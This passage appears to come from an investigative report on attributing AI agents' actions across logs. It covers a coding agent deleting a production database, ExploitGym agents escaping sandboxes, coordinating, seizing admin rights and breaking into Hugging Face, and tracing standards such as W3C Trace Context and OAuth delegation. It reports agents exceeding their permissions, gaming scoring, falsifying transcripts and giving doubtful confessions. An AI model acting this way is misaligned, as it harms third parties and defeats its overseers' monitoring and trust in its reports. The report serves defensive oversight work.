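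Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It matches Crane's on the token, the request and the immediate deletion. It adds that deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have given PocketOS 48 hours to undo the deletion. The API operation had no such delay until Railway added one after the incident.

The two accounts differ on tokens. Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's documentation supports his claim that narrower tokens existed. Its *Public API Reference* already distinguished team tokens from account-wide ones in August 2025, and its *Public API*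 now lists a project token that works in only one environment of one project.

Crane's argument about operations is stronger. None of Railway's three token types is limited to managing web addresses. The addresses of a live service normally belong to its production environment, so even a project token created for this job might have been able to delete the production volume. Using one would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but perhaps not the project containing that volume.

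The accounts of the backups are harder to reconcile. Before the incident, Railway had warned in its documentation that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" on the website, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for all its customers. He doesn't say which copy Railway restored. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces an April 27 message from Crane saying that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all of it back. Articles based only on Crane's first post, such as Techzine's, describe the loss as permanent.

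Other customers may not get their data back. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked on Railway's forum for the same kind of recovery. The reply called the two situations "very different", because the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume through Railway's own system, where Railway keeps safeguards against that. In August 2026, Railway was still warning customers that volume backups don't protect against deleting the volume itself.

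### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

Crane later asked the agent to explain the deletion, and presents its reply as the agent "on the record, in writing". The agent wrote that it had guessed that "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only". It also quoted an instruction against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and said it had violated every principle it was given.

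The reply is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model doesn't keep a private record of its reasons for each tool call. When asked for one, it generates an answer that fits the conversation so far. Here the conversation presumably included the rules, the deletion and Crane's question, which is enough to produce a convincing admission whether or not it describes what led to the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises taking the details "with a grain of salt" for this reason.

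Goudet Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, goes further and argues that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking on a keyboard. He is right that the reply isn't testimony, but the comparison is too dismissive, since some of what the agent wrote is easy to check. The session log should show whether it opened Railway's documentation before the deletion and whether anyone asked it to delete anything. But no log entry records whether it "guessed", as it claimed. If the agent wrote down a plan before sending the request, that plan is better evidence because it came before anyone knew the outcome, though it may still leave out what drove the choice.

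Agents have also given doubtful accounts of basic facts. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a database belonging to investor Jason Lemkin and told him it had panicked. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also appeared to mislead him about whether he could recover the data. The following May, danniel-porto (2026) wrote in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's agent had reported erasing a volume. After reviewing the screenshots, Railway's support bot replied that the change was marked "Discarded" and had never taken effect. Since the support bot could also be wrong, checking the volume itself would be more reliable than trusting either account.

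Even an accurate confession from the agent would explain only why it sent the request. The request succeeded because the token covered the whole account and the API carried it out without a delay. The agent had no special knowledge of either fact.

### Which records would show the extra access

The log of an identity provider, the system that handles a company's logins, is the natural place to check whether an agent has changed roles or edited permissions. At PocketOS, that log would probably have shown nothing unusual that Friday, because the agent didn't log in or gain a new role, and Railway had issued the token earlier.

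A secrets store keeps passwords and tokens in one protected place and usually records who fetches each one. Infisical's *Railway Connection* describes one that works with Railway tokens. Crane's token was in an ordinary file, so a secrets store would have had no record of the agent reading it. If PocketOS had kept the token in a store that the agent could open, the log would have shown someone fetching the web address token during an unrelated job. That would have been the only warning before the deletion, possibly by just seconds.

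Railway's audit log is the record most likely to show the deletion. According to a March 2026 version of Railway's *Audit Logs*, entries record the event type, time, project, environment, actor and details of the change. The entry should therefore have shown a volume deletion in production, which would have stood out to anyone who knew the agent was working in staging. But Railway recognises only three types of actor: users, Railway staff and Railway's automated systems. An account token carries its owner's permissions, so the entry would probably have named the owner, as if that person had deleted the volume by hand.

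Other companies record more. Modal, another cloud provider, distinguishes people from service users (accounts for programs) in its *Audit Logs*. It also records the network address and whether the request came through the website or from code. These details would have shown that a program sent the request, but not whether it was an agent or an ordinary script using the same person's token.

The entry may also not last long. Railway keeps audit logs for 48 hours on its cheapest plans, 30 days on its Pro plan and 18 months for large companies. Crane doesn't say which plan PocketOS had, but on one of the cheapest, the entry would have had less than 18 hours left when he published his post. Anyone who saved it in time could compare it with the agent's session log, using the time of the request and the volume identifier in the agent's command.

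## Why the evidence is scattered, and what that meant in the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

The PocketOS agent deleted a database with one request, so an investigator could work out most of what happened from two records, one at each company. Larger incidents leave evidence in many more places. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI had seen warning signs since May, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, but neither company knew whose agents were responsible until July 20.

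### Five causes of scattering

The agent's software, the operating system and the network keep separate records and use different identifiers. One action may therefore appear as a tool call in the agent's records, a process number in the operating system's and an address in the network's. Someone then has to work out that all three entries describe the same event.

Different teams and companies own these records. Two companies can most easily discover that they are investigating the same event by comparing their records, but they have little reason to do that until they already suspect it.

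Shared accounts make even a single log hard to read, as with the shop's `reporting` account. An agent that uses several logins also leaves its entries under several names.

Delay also separates an action from its evidence, because records and effects can both appear late and many logs expire.

Finally, records can be incomplete or wrong. Logs on a temporary machine can be lost when it shuts down, and an agent that controls a machine may be able to change the logs stored there.

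### How the test went wrong

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. To pass, it had to break into a target program and bring back a "flag", a piece of text that proved it had got in. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network for many research jobs to share.

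Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left notes for one another in Artifactory, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Some agents then reached the internet and, from there, Hugging Face.

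In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. OpenAI let them investigate on its premises.

### The signals, in order

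The earliest warning came from inside OpenAI. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as instances of internet access that the company had not allowed. This was a month before the ExploitGym agents caused any alarm, and the models involved were still in training. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom it told.

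The news article *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) blurs this point by saying that the company saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run. According to the technical report, the decision to let an evaluation continue came a month later, after a different warning.

That warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many entry points on a network to see which respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

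Late on July 4, the volume of the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable. They had gained administrator rights over it the day before and kept them for more than a week. The outage is clearer evidence of agents overloading a shared service than anything GitHub or AWS has published, because OpenAI itself names its agents as the cause.

On July 5, responders working on the outage found an unauthorised user account and package collections, changed settings, and add-ons that could run commands. They concluded that someone or something had administrator-level control. OpenAI took Artifactory offline that day, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. It then built a replacement, which also cleared the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

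OpenAI's table of events lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6 and a successful one at 00:06 UTC on July 8. A new message board appeared later that day. OpenAI reports no alert between the rebuild and July 19, although the agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 to 13.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week, after its automated triage connected several alerts. On July 16 it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes an autonomous agent system working through a large number of short-lived sandboxes. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them.

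A later and fuller account from Hugging Face, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups between July 9 and July 13, an average of nearly three actions a minute for four and a half days. According to Fortune (2026), most of the actions failed. Hugging Face recovered them from the agents' logs in a code sandbox the agents had used, and matched them with logs from its own platform. Hugging Face therefore had part of an agent log, but could not tell from it who had started the agents.

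On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. It did so as a worried customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related requests connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's secrets store and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

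The link with Hugging Face emerged on July 20. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion it had suffered. Hugging Face said its investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that had already been cancelled.

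| Signal | Who held it | What it could not show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Message-board use and internet access, around May 26 | An internal team at OpenAI | Whether this was one odd agent or a habit that many agents were learning |
| Port-sweep alert, June 27 | OpenAI's on-call responders | That agents already had administrator rights over Artifactory |
| Artifactory outage, July 4 | OpenAI's monitoring systems | What the agents were using the service for |
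| Unauthorised account and settings, July 5 | OpenAI's incident responders | Why the agents wanted control, or that they would look for another way out |
| Alerts and action log, July 9 to 16 | Hugging Face | Whose agents they were |
| Identity alert, July 19 | OpenAI's security team | Any connection with Hugging Face |
| Matching credentials, July 20 | Both companies, each with its own copy | Which of the many agents had taken them |

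### How much each cause mattered

Divided ownership best explains the delay from July 16 to July 20. Each company had part of the evidence, and one exchange between them was enough to connect it. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server, but that was weak evidence on its own, since attackers often send traffic through other victims' machines. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but no reason to search them for Hugging Face.

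Faster contact at that stage might have prevented some of the damage inside OpenAI on July 19, but it would have been too late to prevent the intrusion, which had ended on July 13. If OpenAI had told Hugging Face on July 17 that it was running thousands of agents on hacking tests, someone might have connected those tests to the intrusion, though a customer asking about its own data has no obvious reason to mention them.

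Other owners also held evidence. The outside storage account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". One agent also took over a customer's application on the cloud provider Modal, whose own platform stayed secure. Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. That figure is second-hand, from a report in the Guardian, and doesn't show how many of the organisations were harmed.

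Many research jobs at OpenAI used the same Artifactory login by design, so an entry under that login in Artifactory's records could have come from any of them. OpenAI had listed "insufficient attribution" of a model's network actions among the risks its controls were supposed to address. After the July outage, it removed the shared login from new jobs for security reasons, but this did not make the agents easier to identify, and some of their later entries carried no login.

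Investigators had to attribute those entries by their content. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and searched the agents' transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From the matches, they concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This method works for messages because they are long and distinctive, but it would be much harder to use on a short database query that a dozen programs might send.

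At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that real users had left exposed on the internet. Hugging Face's records would have listed the agents' early actions under those users' names, just as Railway's audit log probably showed the PocketOS token owner's name.

The division into layers caused harm because of a choice about what to monitor. OpenAI already had software that read its agents' written reasoning, and used it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations in question. The network alert on June 27 showed that something was probing the network, but the agents wrote quite openly about what they were trying to do.

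Even the agents' reasoning has not settled what they wanted. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and the technical report says much the same. Wijk and colleagues studied the transcripts and concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had access to the same reasoning, so the disagreement can't come only from missing records.

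Delay in the records seems to have mattered least. The June alert came within a day of the agents gaining administrator rights, and responders opened a security incident the day after the outage began. Responders lost time interpreting the evidence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of days.

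The transcripts that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate when each action took place before they could line the transcripts up with the message board.

### Records with gaps and false entries

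Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its sandbox had restarted, and some appeared to end early. Wijk and colleagues estimate they had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board between July 7 and July 13. A few messages passed through outside services, so they never reached the board.

They found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), all in small tests. They can't rule out having missed subtler changes.

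The technical report says that no attempt OpenAI observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors "ultimately see". That is hard to reconcile with false entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied, unless the graders and monitors read a different copy. OpenAI doesn't say that they do.

The secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials. But an agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the infrastructure records too, and investigators would then have no obvious independent record to check against its transcript.

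### What the outside investigators could not examine

Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, about 1.2 million entries from the message board, and transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. They could request more data, and OpenAI provided it several times, but they had no direct access to records from its infrastructure. They also couldn't question the internal model that had done most of the work.

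OpenAI had the reviewers study the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost everything they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. This left out the activity during training in May and the July 19 break-in at OpenAI's research cluster. The agreement also excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how OpenAI had investigated it. The reviewers did not see the technical report before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

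This seriously limits what can be established about who knew what, since the late-May observation, the June 27 decision and the July 5 findings all rest on OpenAI's account alone. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". That is a strong word for a review that OpenAI apparently didn't have to allow, but they are right that nobody outside OpenAI has checked the most awkward part of the story.

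The investigators also relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and made mistakes that took them some time to catch. They noticed no deliberate deception but aren't confident that they would have noticed it.

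OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text by Wijk and colleagues, who say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

### Two other late discoveries

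In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This became known only in August, at least 32 days later. A log kept for 30 days, like the one on Railway's Pro plan, would no longer have held the entry. AWS's 90-day history would almost certainly still have had it, but that history doesn't record reads of individual files, which would matter most to anyone worried about medical records.

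Evidence can be hard to find even when one company holds all of it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 sessions for incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. It reported three and missed a fourth, which it disclosed in September.

Such a search is difficult because false alarms can far outnumber real cases. Suppose each incident took up one session, and a reviewing program wrongly flagged only one harmless session in a thousand. It would produce about 141 false alarms and, at best, four real cases. People would have to examine every flagged session, and making the program less sensitive to save time would risk missing one of the four.

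An agent's log may also fail to show whether its target was a dummy or a real company. If the agent believes it is attacking a practice target, its commands and reasoning can look the same in both cases. The target's owner can tell the difference at once, so checking the addresses in the transcripts against a list of approved test machines would probably find more than rereading the transcripts.

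### Unjoined signals, or no duty to act

On one reading of the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had enough evidence to see the danger but never combined it. An internal team knew about the message board and the internet access in May, and responders rediscovered the board in June. Yet in July, according to OpenAI, neither the board nor the importance of the agents' messages was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Those leaders approved fixes suited to a hacked package store, and the agents resumed work two days later.

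Another reading is that people saw the signals but nobody was required to act on them. The decision on June 27 is the best evidence for this. Responders had already correctly linked a network alert to a particular evaluation, and they knew that its agents were communicating and moving through the network, but the run continued. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them, which is consistent with both readings.

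Later reporting gives the second some support. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times story about two employees who told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on time. The Times saw the messages, but the employees remained anonymous. Their complaint was about monitoring in general, so it doesn't show that any executive knew of the message board.

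In Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who worked on safety reporting at OpenAI before he resigned, says the company deals with safety problems only after they appear. This broader criticism fits what happened in June and July, but it is a judgement about the company's culture and adds no new evidence about who saw which alert.

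OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the article it published the same day says "should have". The article also promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. These promises suggest that finding the evidence was not the company's only problem.

The second reading seems better for June and the first for July 17 to 20, when the intrusion was already over. So the lack of a duty to act probably mattered more for protecting Hugging Face. But the on-call staff deserve some sympathy, because ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a port sweep during a run is not very surprising, and June 27 was a Saturday. They might well have stopped the run if they had known that agents in training had reached the internet a month earlier and that agents in this evaluation now controlled Artifactory.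 A rule for when to stop is therefore useful only if the staff applying it can see enough of this kind of evidence.

OpenAI has since changed the evidence that responders see and how they must respond. For sensitive jobs, automated investigators now compare an agent's transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

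OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is limited evidence of how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this incident, and Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

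The replay probably starts from a later escape, on July 9, rather than from the first outside connection after the rebuild. OpenAI's table of events puts that connection about 76 hours before confidential data was first taken from Hugging Face's systems, so an alert half an hour after the connection would have given about 76 hours' warning, not the 30 hours in the replay.

A replay can't show what people would have done with the alert, and the people who received one on June 27 let the run continue. A case from September is better evidence of how people respond. A model in training reached the internet through a fault in the network settings, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for its most advanced models.

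## Carrying an identifier from the agent to every system it touches

Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion used wording to match messages to agents, because many entries had no reliable identifier. A company can avoid much of that work by giving each agent session an identifier at the start and sending it with every request. Each system that receives a request writes the identifier in its own records, and anyone who can read those records can link them by searching for it. This works only if every program between the agent and the final service passes the identifier on and the service keeps it.

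### The trace header

Website engineers already work this way, because one click on a page can involve dozens of programs. Many of their tools use the format in W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. Its main part is `traceparent`, a header, which is a line of information sent along with a web request. This is a typical value:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

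| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace ID | `4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736` | The whole trace; it stays the same at every step |
| Parent ID | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The span that sent this request; it changes at every step |
| Flags | `01` | The sender may have recorded this trace (`00` means it did not) |

A program that receives the header and takes part in tracing keeps the trace ID and creates an ID for its own span. It records the incoming parent ID as that span's parent. When it calls another program, it puts its own span ID in the parent field. If the header is missing or malformed, the program starts a new trace, and the link to the earlier steps is lost.

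In the shop's revenue report, the spans might look like this, with each ID cut to its first four characters:

| Span | Own ID | Parent ID |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works on the manager's request | `5b8e` | none |
| Tool call runs `weekly_revenue.py` | `00f0` | `5b8e` |
| Script runs | `b7ad` | `00f0` |
| Query to the orders database | `5399` | `b7ad` |
| Query to the warehouse | `eee1` | `b7ad` |

An engineer can follow the parent IDs from the database query back to the manager's request in three steps. Each header contains only the immediate parent's ID, so this works only if every span in between is kept. If the script's span were missing, both queries would still have the right trace ID, but nobody could tell from the IDs which of the agent's tool calls had started them.

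### Common names for agents' steps

The header links spans but doesn't describe them, and OpenTelemetry is trying to standardise the descriptions. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one kind of span for running an agent and another for executing a tool, with fields for the agent's name, identifier and version. It also has a field for the conversation, which is useful because a trace usually covers one request, while a conversation can include many requests over several days.

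These conventions still have the status "Development", so the names can change, and some already have. According to Greptime (2026), which sells a database for monitoring data, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry advises existing tools to keep producing the older names unless a user opts in to the new ones. A company with two agents may therefore have both names in its records, and a search for one name will miss the records that use the other.

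OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to their own repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) dates the move to June 2026 and says the new repository had no official release as of August 21. This is a nuisance for anyone building dashboards, but it matters less for joining records, which relies on the trace ID. W3C first recommended the trace ID's format in 2020.

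The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, now has a fixed place for the trace ID. An MCP client in the agent's software sends each tool call to an MCP server, which runs the tool. The two programs sometimes communicate directly on one machine without a web request, so there may be no header. The client can instead put the values a header would carry in a part of the message named `_meta`. A proposal that the MCP project has marked as final fixes the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` (for each tracing product's own data) and `baggage` (for other labels that travel with the request). If one program wrote `traceparent` and another looked for `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, the trace would break.

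The Model Context Protocol (2026) project lists this among the minor changes in its July 28 specification. In a post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) developers describe a trace that follows a tool call through the client, the server and whatever the server calls, shown as a single tree. The convention covers only how to name the fields when a program sends them, and doesn't require anyone to send or store them.

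Support also depends on the software version. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* describes a client that adds the trace values to outgoing tool calls. Strands had to patch private parts of version 1 of the official `mcp` package to read these values on the server side, but version 2 passes them on without patches. Kludex (2026), a developer who proposed built-in tracing for MCP in March, notes that the proposed code records no spans until the user sets up a tracing tool.

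### Who is acting, and for whom

The sender sets the trace ID, and the receiving system has no way to check it. W3C warns that an attacker could forge trace IDs and make monitoring data unusable. An agent that writes its own commands could also put any value in the header. W3C also forbids personal information in these fields, so the manager's name has to be sent some other way.

Credentials are better evidence of identity because the receiving system checks them. Giving each agent its own account is the simplest improvement, and probably the best one for a company that can make only one change. If the shop's agent logged in to the orders database as `report-agent` instead of `reporting`, nobody would confuse its queries with the sales dashboard's. This works even if every program along the way drops the trace header, because databases and cloud services normally record the account.

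An account for each agent doesn't distinguish between its sessions, and a busy agent may have hundreds a day. Short-lived credentials can identify the session. When a program assumes a role in AWS, it supplies a session name of up to 64 characters and receives temporary credentials. CloudTrail includes that name in its entries for operations performed with those credentials. A 32-character trace ID fits, so an engineer can search the cloud audit log for the same value that appears in the agent's trace. The credentials also expire, typically within hours, so a token left in an old settings file, like the one the PocketOS agent found, would no longer work.

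Role changes complicate this, because each new role can come with a new session name. AWS has a second field, the source identity, that stays the same through later role changes. With this field set, the last entry in the shop's chain from `report-agent` to `db-maintenance` could still identify the agent that started the chain. The software that issues credentials should set both fields, because an agent that sets its own session name could choose a misleading one.

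None of this shows whom the agent was working for. A delegation token does, by naming both the user and the agent. The usual way to get one is OAuth token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised in 2020. OAuth is the system behind many of the screens that ask whether an app may use someone's account. The exchange has four steps:

1. The agent's software sends an authorisation server one token that represents the manager and another that represents the agent, and names the service it wants to use.
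2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this manager.
3. The server returns a new signed token, usually with a short life and limited permissions.
4. The agent's software presents the new token to the service, which checks the signature.

The important part of the new token looks like this:

`{"sub": "manager", "act": {"sub": "report-agent"}, "scope": "orders:read"}`

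The `sub` (subject) claim names the person whose authority the token represents, and the `act` (actor) claim names the party using the token. If the reporting agent passes the job to a sub-agent, the server can issue another token that names the sub-agent as the actor, with `report-agent` nested inside as the previous actor. Under the standard, a service must base its access decision only on the subject and the current actor, and earlier actors are included only as a record.

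Without the `act` claim, the agent would be impersonating the manager, and the service's log would look as if she had run the query herself. Naming both parties also helps with the confused deputy problem, because a service that receives both names can refuse a junior colleague's request for salary data even if the shared agent has access to it.

This helps an investigator only if the service records both names. Neither claim identifies the agent's session, so the company also needs to add a session field or keep a list of which session received each token.

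### Tags on database queries

Database connections usually have no HTTP headers, so a program can instead send the trace ID in a comment in the query, such as `/* traceparent='00-4bf9…-5399…-01' */`. The database ignores the comment when it runs the query but includes it when it logs the query's text.

Tagging queries with comments has two drawbacks. PostgreSQL's activity view cuts off query text at 1,024 bytes by default, so it won't show a tag at the end of a long query. A tag can also prevent a cache from reusing results if the cache matches the exact text of queries. If each of the eight sub-agents' warehouse queries in the earlier example included a different span ID, no two queries would match, and the bill could go from about $340 back up to $2,730.

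The other option is to keep the tag outside the query. PostgreSQL lets a program set a name of up to 63 characters when it connects, which is long enough for a 55-character `traceparent` value. But programs often keep connections open and reuse them for different jobs. If the program doesn't update the name, the database will label one session's queries with another session's tag, which is worse than having no tag. Data warehouses such as BigQuery accept labels on individual queries, which avoids both problems.

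### The revenue report with one identifier

Suppose the shop turns on tracing in its agent's software, and an engineer edits `weekly_revenue.py` to read the trace ID and add it to both queries as a comment. The next Monday, the manager asks for the report again and shoppers complain that the checkout is slow. The engineer finds a slow query in the orders database, copies the trace ID from its comment and searches for it in other systems.

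| Record | What the entry shows | Where the trace ID appears |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's trace | The tool call ran `weekly_revenue.py` from 9:02:10 to 9:02:51 | The trace ID of the tool call's span |
| Orders database's slow-query log | A query under `reporting` began at 9:02:14 and took 31 seconds | A comment in the query |
| Warehouse's query history | A query read 0.4 TiB | A label on the query |

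The warehouse query's charge, at $6.25 per TiB, is

0.4 TiB × $6.25 = $2.50

A query from the sales dashboard, which shares the `reporting` account, would not have had this trace ID. Unless someone copied the ID, the slow query came from the script, which came from the agent. The engineer can also tell the manager that her report costs $2.50 a week in warehouse charges.

The search takes about a minute, but the database had to be logging slow queries already, which many databases don't do by default, and the engineer needed permission to read the warehouse's history. The trace ID also doesn't prove that the query slowed the checkout, because another program might have been overloading the database at the same time.

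### From linked requests to linked decisions

A trace shows which request led to which, but rarely why. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent deleting a file. The deletion looks the same whether the user asked for it or the agent followed an instruction hidden in a document it retrieved. They compared nine existing kinds of record on six questions, including where a risk entered and what harm it caused, and rated tracing as partial on all six. Only their own design got full marks, and they did the grading themselves, so the ranking deserves some scepticism, though the example doesn't depend on it.

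PROV-AGENT, which Souza and colleagues published in 2025, is a research design for linking an agent's decisions to the work that follows. It builds on PROV, a W3C model that represents history as a graph of things, activities and the people or programs responsible for them. PROV-AGENT adds the agent's prompts, model calls, model responses and tool uses, and connects them in the same graph to the ordinary steps of a scientific workflow, such as reading a sensor or running a simulation.

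For the shop's report, such a graph would lead from the manager's prompt to the model's response, then to the script, the two queries and the spreadsheet. An engineer who found a wrong figure in the spreadsheet could work backwards to the response that chose the script, or forwards from a bad response to everything that used its results. Working forwards is harder with an ordinary trace because a file may pass between jobs with different trace IDs.

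Souza and colleagues tested the design on a workflow that spanned laboratory equipment, cloud services and a supercomputer, and showed that it could answer questions of this kind. The test didn't establish how much agent activity the graph would miss in an ordinary company. Developers have to mark the tools they want recorded, so the graph would miss an unmarked script, just as a trace would. Wang and colleagues caution that a link in any graph like this doesn't show that the agent had a good reason for its decision, because a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

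### Proposals from standards bodies

Most current proposals concern identity. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, outlining a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards such as OAuth. NIST also sought comments on how to keep tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and connect those actions to a person's authorisation. A demonstration would give companies an example to copy, but it wouldn't require software makers to record anything.

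Engineers at the IETF have been drafting a standard for transaction tokens. These short-lived, signed tokens combine a transaction identifier with the identity of the user and the calling program. Services inside one company would pass the token along with each request. The signature would prevent a script from changing the identifier undetected, which it can do with a trace header. The draft covers services that trust the same issuer, so it would help the shop with its own systems but not with the outside warehouse.

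*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that the logging needed for traceability lags well behind official calls for it, citing NIST's risk management framework and Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which covers automatic logging in high-risk systems. It proposes tamper-evident logs, with identifiers and event formats that several organisations could share. The paper covers the history of a model, such as who approved it and which version was running. That history could show who allowed the shop to use the agent, but not which query the agent ran on Monday.

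### Where the chain breaks

The script is the most likely place for the shop's chain to break. The agent's software can put the trace ID in an environment variable, a named value that programs normally pass to the programs they start. The script and the database client would both receive it, but `weekly_revenue.py`, which someone wrote last year, has no code to read it. A common standard would help because database libraries could then read the variable and tag queries automatically. Old scripts would gain tags when someone updated their libraries. A standard can't help with a script that clears its environment or an unusual tool that nobody maintains.

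Scheduled jobs lose the identifier because the scheduler starts each run instead of the agent, so each run begins a new trace. If the agent set up a nightly job on Monday, reusing Monday's trace ID every night would produce a trace that never ended. It is better to store the ID with the job and have each new trace link back to the original trace. OpenTelemetry already supports such links. A standard could give schedulers a field for the original ID, but an agent that edits the schedule as plain text might leave the field blank.

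When programs share a credential, as OpenAI's research jobs shared an Artifactory login, the login doesn't show which program used it, and no tracing standard can change that. Trace IDs can tell the programs apart only if every program sends them reliably. To remove the ambiguity from the login itself, someone has to create separate accounts, work out what access each needs and move every program over. The standards for this have existed for years, but companies put it off because the work is tedious and can break working systems.

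Even a service that receives the trace ID may not record it. W3C requires tracing tools to forward the header but doesn't require services to store it in their audit logs. CloudTrail has no standard field for it, so operators have to use the session name instead. A standard for audit logs could add such a field, but each provider would still have to adopt it and pay for the extra storage. Customer requests for the field would probably achieve more than another specification.

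Sampling loses records that the systems did connect properly. Companies often keep only a fraction of their traces to save money. If three systems record parts of the same trace and each independently keeps one in 100, the chance of keeping all three parts is

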